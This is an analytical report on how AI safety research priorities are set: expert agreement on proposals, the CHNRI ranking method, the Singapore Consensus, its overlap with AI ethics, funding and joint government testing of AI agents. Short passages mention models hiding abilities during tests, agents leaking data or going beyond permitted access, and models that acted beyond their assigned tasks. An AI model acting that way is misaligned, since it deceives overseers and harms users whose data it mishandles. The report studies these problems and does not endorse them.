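Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety took part in the study. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that current tests of safety measures have missed. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, first alone, and then revised their scores after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

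Before discussion, researchers in different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement between pairs was 49% across all judgements. It rose only among the revised judgements in which researchers reported strong confidence, where it reached 68%. These made up less than a fifth of the total.

Agreement was higher when one proposal was clearly better in a researcher's eyes. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices. For the 50 pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. These numbers show that researchers can often recognize a large difference in quality, but they exclude most of the close decisions that a grant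 committee has to make. (The best AI model tested agreed with the human choices 60% of the time.)

Baig and colleagues also used a language model to sort the recorded discussions by the cause of each disagreement:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work more widely | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
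| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both researchers found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Nearly a quarter of the disagreements came from misreading or unclear writing, which better procedures could reduce. The two largest causes are harder to remove. Someone who expects a technique to fail on more capable models will reject a proposal that uses it, and more discussion may not change that expectation.

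The result is striking because all ten people did empirical AI safety research and came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. A panel that included ethics researchers would probably have disagreed at least as much. But ten people are a small sample, some judged topics outside their expertise, and the model-written proposals had passed through several rounds of filtering, which may have made them unusually hard to tell apart. The 53% figure is therefore not a general measure of how well AI safety experts agree, but it gives some reason to doubt that people who all endorse "better evaluations" would fund the same evaluation project.

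### How health researchers rank research openly

Health researchers have faced the same problem for longer, and many now use the CHNRI method, named after the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative. A panel of 15 experts developed it between 2005 and 2007 with World Bank funding. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools*, which describes a project that uses the method, reports that more than 200 published studies are based on it.

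Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the first 50 exercises and described the usual steps. A small team first defines the health problem, who should benefit, how soon the results should arrive and how much risk investors will accept. Researchers and others then suggest questions to study, and the team merges duplicates to produce a list of no more than about 200. A larger group of experts judges every question on that list against each of five standard criteria:

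- **Answerability:** could a study answer the question?
- **Effectiveness:** would the resulting treatment or measure work?
- **Deliverability:** could people put it into practice?
- **Burden reduction:** could it substantially reduce the amount of disease?
- **Equity:** would it help to reduce unfair differences in health?

The answers are simple, such as yes or no, and the organizers turn them into a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion. Rudan and colleagues call this score "collective optimism". Other people with a stake in the result, such as patients or officials, can then decide how much each criterion counts. The final score is the weighted average.

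Suppose a panel judged two AI projects this way, one to detect abilities that models hide during tests and one to make audits for hiring discrimination cheaper. "Burden" would then mean harm from AI rather than from disease.

| Criterion | Detecting hidden abilities | Cheaper discrimination audits |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 80 | 90 |
| Effectiveness | 60 | 70 |
| Deliverability | 70 | 60 |
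| Burden reduction | 90 | 50 |
| Equity | 40 | 90 |
| **Equal weights** | **68.0** | **72.0** |
| **Double weight on burden reduction** | **71.7** | **68.3** |

The audits rank first with equal weights, but the detection project ranks first if the stakeholders count burden reduction twice. The experts' judgements about the projects stay the same, so everyone can see that the weights changed the order. *Expert Survey*, by contrast, had respondents judge an area's benefits in a single importance rating, under a definition of severe harm that the researchers had already chosen.

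CHNRI exercises also measure how much the scorers agree. A common method is to find the share of scorers who gave the most frequent answer to each criterion, then average those shares. If nine out of ten scorers say yes on one criterion and six out of ten on another, agreement across the two is 75%. *Setting research priorities for maternal, newborn and child health*, a 2025 study in Afghanistan, calculated this level of agreement alongside the priority scores. Having both figures helps a funder distinguish between a middling project that nobody feels strongly about and one that divides the panel.

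The method would fix some of the weaknesses of the AI surveys. The first 50 exercises had an average of 48 scorers, and organizers ask scorers to judge the whole list, so the same people compare different kinds of research. An area would not drop out just because only two people had chosen its category. However, scorers would have to judge subjects they know less well, although they could leave an answer blank.

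Some results from health are also relevant to AI. When researchers knew little about a health problem's size, causes or possible remedies, scorers usually put descriptive research first. This resembles the preference for evaluation and monitoring in *Expert Survey*, and suggests that AI experts may favour measurement partly because their field is young. Where effective treatments existed but people weren't receiving them, research on delivery often came first. Basic research did better when the organizers gave it more than ten years to produce results.

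AI researchers using CHNRI would still have to argue about risk. Health experts can often consult data on how many people a disease kills, but no such data exist for loss of control over AI. To score burden reduction, AI researchers would have to rely on the same forecasts they disagree about now. The advantage is that this disagreement would appear under one criterion, separate from whether a study is feasible and whether its results would be usable.

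The procedure also gives its organizers considerable power, because a small team merges and words the questions. Rudan and colleagues warn that this step can introduce bias and that promising ideas may never reach the list. They also report that 30 to 70% of the people invited typically respond. Only 13 of the first 50 exercises involved outside stakeholders, who are meant to bring in values beyond those of the researchers. In 2017 the method's developers said they still needed to show that its rankings influenced what funders paid for.

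## Does the agreement include researchers who study bias, fairness and present harms?

Few of the people behind the Singapore Consensus specialize in bias, fairness or the harms of systems already in use. Members of the AI safety community greatly outnumber them on both contributor lists. Both editions cover some serious present harms, especially the 2026 edition, but neither has a section on discrimination. Critics of technical AI safety had given a reason to expect this two years before the first Singapore meeting.

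### Does a technical agenda decide what counts as safety?

Some critics argue that a technical research agenda settles part of the dispute about risk before anyone discusses it. The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023 by Lazar, a philosopher, and Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House science office. They observed that big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large models that companies adapt for many uses. Lazar and Nelson concluded that the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions, and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit AI's current and potential dangers.

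A sociotechnical approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a government uses a language model to flag suspicious benefit claims. Engineers can test how often it flags honest people. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether overworked staff ever overrule the model, and whether a wrongly accused person can appeal in time to pay the rent. Making the model slightly more accurate would not help much if nobody reads the appeals of people it still wrongly flags.

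Lazar and Nelson's objection applies to both Singapore documents, although it predates them. A group that limits itself to technical research excludes problems like the unread appeal before anyone can argue that they matter. The 2025 edition states that technical solutions are not sufficient, which is part of the objection, but it adds none of the missing research to the list.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for a wider definition of AI safety that fully includes work on bias, misinformation and privacy, so that people judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. Under this approach, an agenda could still leave out discrimination, for example because its compilers considered the research less tractable. But they would need to argue for this, and the Singapore documents contain no such argument.

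The narrow scope can reasonably be defended. A list of every effect of AI on society would be enormous, and a one-day meeting could hardly have produced it. It is also unclear what the critics want added. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) cites official US and British documents that already use the word "sociotechnical", so governments have at least accepted the vocabulary. But *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of its analysis, partly because it remains unclear what the term means in practice and how such work differs from other safety research.

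The organizers had a more specific proposal available. Seven weeks before the first Singapore meeting, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) posted *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which suggested a set of research areas that treat AI systems as parts of larger social systems. The group included well-known safety researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, as well as Julian Michael, who also contributed to the 2025 Consensus. But the Consensus does not list this agenda among the 13 frameworks it drew on.

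### Who took part?

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists 113 people, counting each name once. The 2026 edition lists 115, leaving aside the secretariat. Sorting them by the first institution beside each name gives these rough totals:

| Type of institution | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 46 | 34 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 20 | 21 |
| Governments and intergovernmental bodies | 21 | 17 |
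| Non-profits | 26 | 37 |
| Not classified | 0 | 6 |

The range of employers is wide, but the range of interests is narrower. Of the 26 people from non-profits in 2025, about 18 worked for organizations that deal mainly with the safety or risks of advanced AI, such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Only one of the 26, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, came from an organization closely associated with the AI ethics community. She had previously led Twitter's machine learning ethics team.

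Other people on the 2025 list have ties to ethics or social science. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has worked extensively on AI ethics, and Jiahao Chen of New York City's technology office has published on algorithmic fairness. Lan Xue, a member of the planning committee, studies public policy, and Robert Trager of Oxford is a political scientist. The list therefore includes some social scientists, but most of them study governments and international relations. It has far fewer sociologists, anthropologists and people who study discrimination.

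The 2026 list is somewhat broader, with four fairly clear cases among 115 people. Chowdhury took part again. The other three are Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian group that studies technology and society, and two people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible uses of the technology.

Four is probably an underestimate, because the lists give people's employers but not their disciplines. A computer scientist at a university may study fairness, and the list wouldn't show it. Some researchers also work in both communities. Stephen Casper, for example, has published on AI audits at FAccT, one of the two main AI ethics conferences. The lists also don't show whom the organizers invited or who declined, so a low number could reflect the organizers' choices, ethics researchers' lack of interest, or both.

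Ethics researchers influenced the text more than they helped write it. The 2025 edition cites work on the weaknesses of audits and benchmarks by Abeba Birhane and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, two prominent critics of how companies build and audit AI, but neither of them appears on either contributor list. The drafters deserve credit for citing them, but the citations don't show that they would endorse the priorities. SCAI invited the global research community to comment on the 2025 text, but outsiders would have found it much harder to change the scope, which the committee had set before the meeting.

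### How separate are the two communities?

Two studies of published research suggest that the imbalance in Singapore reflects a wider separation, although both probably overstate how deep it is.

Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched each author's papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. Authors whose papers matched only one list counted as pure safety or pure ethics, and the rest counted as mixed. They report that 83.1% of co-authorship links stayed within one community, but this figure seems to leave out the mixed authors, who made up 51.0% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

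Judging from the published numbers, the 83.1% appears to cover only links between pure authors, the half who had stayed on one side. Pure safety authors had 73.5% of their links with one another, and pure ethics authors had 68.2%. If every link joined two pure authors, then for every 100 links between the communities there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 links within a community, or 83.1%. The separation among pure authors is real, since random pairing would have kept only about half of their links within a community.

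The 51.0% figure also calls for caution. The safety terms include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics terms include "copyright" and "misinformation", so a fairness researcher who once mentioned validation could count as mixed. Only 9.5% of the papers matched both lists. It seems likely that many researchers have touched on both subjects but few combine them in one paper. This does not fit well with the idea of two closed camps, and it suggests that the organizers of a future Singapore meeting could find plenty of people able to talk to both.

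Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the communities is fragile. They write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, although their detailed results are about authors. They measured bridging by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost all of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, which would be true even if safety and ethics had not split.

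Their results on distance are mixed. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs within five steps, noticeably fewer than the 21.5% connected when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so ethics researchers were slightly less connected to each other than to safety researchers. Co-authorship is also a demanding test, because people can read and agree with one another without writing a paper together.

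### Four ways to deal with the divide

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* looked at what papers contain instead of who wrote them. It covered 3,555 papers, split almost equally between safety and ethics, and used a language model to score each one from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how seriously a paper deals with the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high gives four modes:

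| Mode | What researchers do | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Leave the other side's arguments alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share a venue or document but keep to separate concerns | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Set out disagreements openly and work together where possible | High | High | 59 |

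The study classifies 95.4% of the papers with available full texts as disengaged. It describes this mode as a "deliberate refusal" to engage, but the scoring doesn't test for refusal. A paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score, which alone keeps it out of the two high-engagement modes. Someone who writes about making an image classifier work on blurry photographs may have had no reason to discuss racial justice. About 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field.

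Most scientific papers are about one narrow problem, so we would expect a high figure even if the two communities got on well. It would help to compare other pairs of fields. If 95% of papers on robustness also ignored interpretability, for instance, we could infer little from the figure about safety and ethics in particular. More informatively, 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of all the safety papers mention the other field but go no further.

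The counts of the rarer modes are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 of the model's classifications by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was at first only moderate, 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had called disengaged. If just 1% of all the papers in that group were really bridging papers, the total number of bridging papers would rise by about 34, or more than half.

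Confrontation with the other field was more than four times as common among ethics papers (1.48%) as among safety papers (0.34%). Some ethics papers argue, for example, that fears of losing control of AI depend on abilities that deployed systems often lack. Safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14% compared with 1.19%), but also twice as likely to fall under coexistence. Safety researchers may be more open to cooperation, or cooperation may require less compromise from them because it usually happens on terms they chose.

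### The problems both communities study

The study found that both fields work on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These are the most obvious topics for a shared agenda, but the Singapore documents cover them unevenly.

Transparency problems include the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions and the lack of information about its training data. Both Singapore editions include research on explaining models, but they focus on finding hidden flaws or deception, which does little to help people contest a decision. Ethics researchers trace training data to find out who is accountable for it or whether a company used someone's work without permission, while safety researchers tend to ask how the data affects a model's abilities.

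Reproducibility covers tests whose results other researchers cannot repeat, or that don't measure what they are meant to. It is the best match with the Singapore agenda. The study found that, among the 163 papers in the three rarer modes, about three-quarters of those from each field discussed what evidence a claim about safety needs. An ethics paper in this group complains that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. A safety paper warns that a method for detecting whether a model is telling the truth may instead detect whether a sentence contains a negation. These are the same kind of mistake, and a way to catch it would help both communities.

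Weak governance is the hardest concern to fit into the agreement. Researchers in both fields worry about poor international coordination and a lack of common standards, but the Singapore documents exclude policy research. They include technical aids such as shared incident reports but leave out much of what ethics researchers study, including who should be liable when a system causes harm.

Existing cooperation also happens mostly outside the technical core of the Singapore agenda. None of the 59 bridging papers addressed making systems robust to errors and attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Bridging papers concentrated on the values an AI system should follow, for instance by using a safety technique to investigate whose moral judgements a model reflects. Engineers and ethicists can apparently find plenty to discuss about values, but there is much less evidence that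 they know how to collaborate on robustness research.

### Is the Singapore process bridging or coexistence?

The Singapore process looks closer to compartmentalized coexistence between safety and ethics researchers than to critical bridging. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* describes bridging in practice as structured disagreement, a shared definition of the problem, and joint work on standards or tests. The Singapore process includes some joint work, because its participants agreed on practices for managing AI agents, but it has little structured disagreement or shared problem definition. Neither edition sets out what the two groups disagree about or explains how discrimination and loss of control might be connected.

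The passage on field tests looks like a small example of coexistence. It lists inequality alongside biological attacks without requiring anyone to say how the concerns interact or which tests should come first. The 2026 edition goes further when it warns about technical work that distracts from bias and unequal power, and it cites several ethics researchers in support. A document with more passages like this warning would be a better candidate for bridging.

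Other groups have tried more directly to bring the two fields together. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a two-day workshop in November 2023 that brought together safety researchers and people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. The organizers, who included Lazar, made the relationship between the fields one of the topics. Curtis and colleagues also begin their agenda by acknowledging that different priorities had set the groups against each other, and then look for overlap.

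Coexistence lets people form a broad coalition and present a united front to regulators without first resolving deep disagreements, which is much of what the Singapore organizers wanted. Its main drawback is that problems that fall between the two fields can go unnoticed. Some methods for reducing toxic speech, for example, have made language models more biased against marginalized groups. The 2026 edition recommends that developers share filters for removing harmful material from training data. Its section on training data discusses cost, accuracy and the number of languages, but not whether a filter might remove more text by or about some groups than others, which an ethics researcher would probably have asked about.

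### Does covering present harms answer the objection?

The Singapore Consensus does address harms happening now. The 2026 edition treats sexual abuse images as a critical priority and cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in one year. It also discusses chatbots that encouraged vulnerable people's harmful beliefs, including cases that ended in suicide. One study it cites found rising emotional dependence on ChatGPT among users of an online forum nearly six months before the mainstream press reported it.

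Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts that Kamala Harris, then US vice president, described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes and asked the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, "is that not existential for her?" The 2025 Consensus mentioned deepfakes mainly as a subject for field tests and a reason to label AI-generated content. A year later, image-based abuse was one of its seven policy areas. This change in priorities moved the document towards the critics, and it is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that the contributors care only about distant catastrophes.

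But people can take present harms seriously and still leave out most of what the AI ethics community studies. The harms that received the most attention in 2026 usually involve someone misusing a model or a model behaving in a way its developer didn't intend. Ethics researchers also study systems that do what their owners want. An employer's software may monitor warehouse staff as designed, and a company may deliberately train a model on people's data without their consent. Better safeguards against misuse would not help, because the dispute is over whether the owners should be allowed to do these things.

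It also matters whether researchers work on a harm or only name it. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* found that papers that integrated or engaged with the other field discussed discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42–50% compared with 35%), but were less likely to work on techniques for measuring or reducing unfairness (18–25% compared with 30%). Some of these differences could be due to chance. The Singapore documents similarly list inequality as something to study without specifying how.

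Methods are another gap. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in deciding what to measure and how to design the system. The study found this approach almost nowhere in safety research. The 2026 edition acknowledges that its conversation leaves out much of the world, including an estimated 3.7 billion people who don't use the internet. It also asks for more inclusive research on AI's effects, but it lists no projects in which affected people would help choose the research questions. Nelson (2026) argues in *Field Theory* that social scientists should study AI systems in their own right. The trials of mental health and labour effects that the Consensus recommends would need many social scientists, and could be a practical way to bring more of them in.

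Ethics researchers might still support most of the list. Many of them want better tests, secure access for outside auditors and honest incident reports, all of which are on it. The survey that scored 105 research areas doesn't show whether they would, because too few people rated its fairness and ethics areas. The organizers could find out fairly cheaply by asking a few hundred recent authors from the two main AI ethics conferences to rate each Singapore item and name what is missing. If these authors rated the items highly, the agreement would be much broader than the contributor lists suggest.

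## Has agreement on research led to funding, joint work or rules?

The Singapore Consensus has led to a second edition and some offers of money, but the grants, joint tests and diplomatic proposals that resemble it mostly have other explanations. The 2025 list drew on existing research agendas, so plenty of later work would have matched it even if the meeting had never happened. The table therefore sorts the main cases by whether the people behind them name the Consensus as a reason, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone.

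| Connection to the Consensus | Cases |
|---|---|
| People named it as a reason | Offers to fund projects on the list; the 2026 edition and its companion report on AI agents |
| The action fits the list, but people explained it in other ways | Tests of AI agents by Singapore and South Korea; joint testing by a network of government institutes; Singapore's proposal for sharing reports of AI incidents |
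| The Consensus asked for it, but it had not happened by July 2026 | Investment in safety research that keeps pace with investment in capabilities |

### Funding

The most direct link between the Consensus and funding is a speech at the May 2026 meeting, where Teo welcomed offers to fund projects chosen through the Consensus. These offers were not yet grants, and Teo was speaking to people who were helping to write the list. The IMDA officials who wrote *Strengthening global AI Safety* had announced no money for it.

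Some grants fund research that the 2025 Consensus recommends but were probably not much influenced by it. fundsforNGOs, a website that advertises grants, describes a call for one joint team from Singapore and South Korea to build tools for detecting deepfakes, including datasets in national languages and dialects. The Consensus also recommends research on identifying AI-generated images. But it came out less than six weeks before applications closed on 18 June 2025, so officials had very probably planned the call already.

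The way governments arrange such calls also limits the influence of a global list. According to *International Grant Calls*, a page from AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, governments agree on these partnerships in pairs, and proposals must match research interests that both sides share. The Consensus would affect the topic only if one of the two governments raised it in the negotiations. A new Singaporean grant for AI research would not be unusual in itself, because AI Singapore was already offering up to S$1 million a project in June 2024, 11 months before the Consensus.

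Private funders sometimes use the same words as the Consensus for different work. In September 2026, *NTU team's AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) described OpenAI grants meant to promote economic opportunity and "societal resilience". One project uses the spending records of 1.5 million South Koreans to predict how people would respond to government policies such as cash handouts. That could help a government cushion job losses from AI, but the 2026 Consensus lists very different work under societal resilience, such as screening DNA orders and tracing harmful models.

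Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals by 23 October 2026 for about $10 million in grants, most of them between $100,000 and $2 million. The grants are for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. Some of this work overlaps with the Consensus, because these countries could test models independently or check whether others are keeping to an agreement. But the foundation says it is funding the work because AI is more likely to be safe if a wider range of democratic countries shapes it, and much of the work would be policy research, which the Consensus excludes. The whole fund is no larger than the sum that respondents to *Expert Survey* were asked to imagine spending on a single research area.

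*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) mainly requested a faster increase in overall investment in safety research, to keep pace with the commercial growth of AI's capabilities. Fourteen months later, Bengio and colleagues repeated the request almost word for word and reported that investment in capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. They also wrote that revenue from the leading models had grown by more than 400% in a year, and that AI investment in 2026 was on track to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, which would be several hundred billion dollars.

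The Consensus may still have increased spending on safety, since funders might have given even less without it. But any effect was too small to close the gap, and a list without budgets probably couldn't have closed it. Companies have less reason to invest in better safety tests than in more capable models, because they expect to sell the models, while much of the benefit of a better test goes to other people.

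### Joint testing

Governments have worked together more on testing than on funding. The best example is a joint evaluation in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described the exercise in January, and a full report followed in June.

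The institutes wrote 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support, software operations and office work. Nobody tried to trick the agents, whereas much of the earlier research had studied attackers who plant hidden instructions. The testers looked for five failures: failing to recognize sensitive data, sharing it with the wrong audience, breaking an organization's policy, using more data than the task needs, and going beyond permitted access. For example, an agent might send a customer the correct refund details along with another customer's address.

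Both institutes used the same scenarios, but each built its own testing system, with simulated users and tools. If agents fail in similar ways in both systems, the failures are less likely to be caused by one system's design.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the full report, found that agents often did the job correctly but handled the data badly. In the Korean institute's runs of two scenarios, agents scored 81.4% to 100.0% for correctness but only 60.8% to 88.9% for safety. In Singapore's runs of another scenario, two models got full marks for correctness every time but never for safety. A company that checked only whether its agent finished the task would have missed the problem.

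The Consensus recommends this sort of research, which is useful to people worried about either privacy or loss of control. However, the institutes trace the project to their own earlier joint tests. They had noticed that existing benchmarks simulated tools incompletely and that agents were sensitive to obviously artificial scenarios.

A network of government institutes ran those earlier tests, starting before the Consensus existed. The first two rounds were in November 2024 and February 2025. *International joint testing exercise*, a page from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the third round, in which representatives of eight countries and the European Commission tested agents. Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Two Korean researchers who worked on the third round, Kihyuk Nam and Taewhi Lee, also contributed to the 2025 Consensus,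 so the influence may have run mostly from people already testing together to the Consensus's list.

The network has since narrowed its mandate. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that its members agreed to the change at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. They also dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). In July 2026 the network issued a best-practice document on matters such as running an evaluation and finding errors in it (NAAIMES, 2026). Governments therefore seem to find it easiest to cooperate on measurement, much as the experts in *Expert Survey* agreed more about measuring danger than about removing it.

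Joint work can also be unequal. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classed Kenya's part in the tests of agents as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan staff wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated the dataset into Kiswahili, helped analyse the results, and received credit as co-authors. But Singapore ran the tests on its own platform and supplied the guides for judging the answers, and there is no record that Kenya could start further tests by itself. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often on Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenyan reviewers with more say over the scoring might have caught some of these errors sooner.

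China is the most important country missing from the network. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China. The network has therefore not extended the cooperation between Chinese and American researchers to government testing. People from China have taken part in less sensitive work. *Strengthening global AI Safety* mentions a Singapore-led exercise in which participants from China, India, Japan and several Southeast Asian countries tested models for regional values and languages. A second exercise in 2026, with participants from 14 countries, found that AI applications protected data inconsistently and lacked adequate safeguards across languages.

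### Singapore's diplomatic proposals

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions. Countries usually negotiate the details later, as they did on climate change. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan also suggested an institution to set common technical standards. He said the main risks were loss of control, weapons made by rogue actors, and political and economic disruption.

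On 28 October the prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme for sharing information about serious AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to report about each. They would then test secure ways of exchanging the information before considering a wider system. The pilot would include near misses, in which something went seriously wrong but nobody was harmed. Aviation authorities already study near misses.

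The pilot matches the research agenda more closely than the convention does. Bengio and colleagues list shared incident reporting among the priorities that cut across all seven of their policy areas. Wong's first step, agreeing on categories, is close to the one Bucknall and colleagues had suggested. Both editions of the Consensus also use aviation as a model, noting that the competitors Boeing and Airbus share safety information. A treaty is outside the scope of a technical agenda, but countries that signed a treaty would need the tests and verification tools the agenda lists.

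Neither Garekar nor AsiaOne mentions the Consensus in reporting these proposals. Reporters leave out much of any speech, so this is only weak evidence that Balakrishnan and Wong did not mention it. Recent events are a simpler explanation for the timing. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had acted beyond their assigned tasks, and in September Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in a declaration calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced models.

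Still, the Consensus may have made the proposals easier to prepare. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on 24 September that countries could agree on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting without regulating AI in the same way. Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, who had contributed to the 2025 Consensus, spoke on a panel at the same event. Officials who had spent two years discussing incident reports with researchers were in a good position to propose a scheme. It is therefore plausible that the Consensus influenced the proposals, but confirming this would require the officials' own account.

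### Where agreement stopped

Contributors to the Consensus have publicly disagreed about whether companies should build the systems that the research is meant to make safe.

Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released a statement on 22 October 2025 about superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute counts 134,015 signatories.

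*The MisAnthropic Statement* followed on 18 November 2026, before Anthropic's first public sale of shares. Its signatories conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company", accusing it of racing to build AI that can improve itself, after warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control.

These are some of the contributors who signed:

| Person | Role in the Consensus | Statement signed |
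|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Committee member for both editions | Superintelligence |
| Stuart Russell | Committee member for both editions | Superintelligence |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Committee member for both editions | Superintelligence |
| Andrew Yao | Committee member in 2026 | Superintelligence |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Contributor in 2025 | Superintelligence |
| Max Tegmark | Committee member for both editions | Anthropic |
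| Stephen Casper | Writing coordinator in 2025, lead writer in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Contributor to both editions | Anthropic |
| Dan Hendrycks | Contributor to both editions | Anthropic |
| Mark Nitzberg | Contributor to both editions | Anthropic |

Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang among the signatories, and *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* quotes Ladish's reasons for signing. Tegmark also leads the institute that organized the superintelligence statement. Bengio and Russell were not on the published list of the Anthropic statement's first-day signatories, but this doesn't show that they reject it.

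The contributors also include employees of the companies these statements oppose. The 2026 list that includes Casper also includes Gabriel Nicholas and Matthew Jagielski of Anthropic, Katherine Lee of OpenAI, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind and Summer Yue of Meta. Four months later, Casper declared Anthropic unsafe. These employees may have their own doubts about superintelligence, but they were working for companies whose plans a prohibition could stop.

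Contributors can consistently agree about research while disagreeing about what companies may do before it is finished. For example, someone who wants superintelligence prohibited and someone who works at a company trying to build it may both want evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested. The first thinks these evaluations are part of what scientists must finish before anyone lifts the prohibition, while the second thinks they can be improved as development continues.

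The gap may be smaller than it looks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Russell as saying that the proposal is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* recounts an exchange in which the policy writer Dean Ball objected that it was unclear how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". He also feared that enforcing the rule worldwide would require an organization with almost unchecked power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone defined "child" or "labour". The signatories had therefore agreed on a principle and left its application open, like Sunstein's constitution writers.

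Singapore's position differs in emphasis from the views of several people on its committee. Balakrishnan told the UN that it was "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake, and argued for good brakes instead. Five days earlier, Miro Plueckebaum, who runs the Singapore AI Safety Hub and contributed to both editions, had published "Pacing AI development is possible" in The Business Times. Slowing development and prohibiting superintelligence are both less than a complete halt, so these views may be compatible, but the Consensus gives no basis for choosing between them.

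Anthropic has critics in both AI safety and AI ethics. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Chowdhury, the contributor most closely associated with AI ethics, signed alongside Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Other signatories disagree even more about risk. They include Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of accelerating AI (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*), and Nate Soares, whose institute warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. People who rank the dangers differently can evidently agree on a political judgement as well as on research. In this case, their agreement set some contributors to the Consensus against other contributors' employer.

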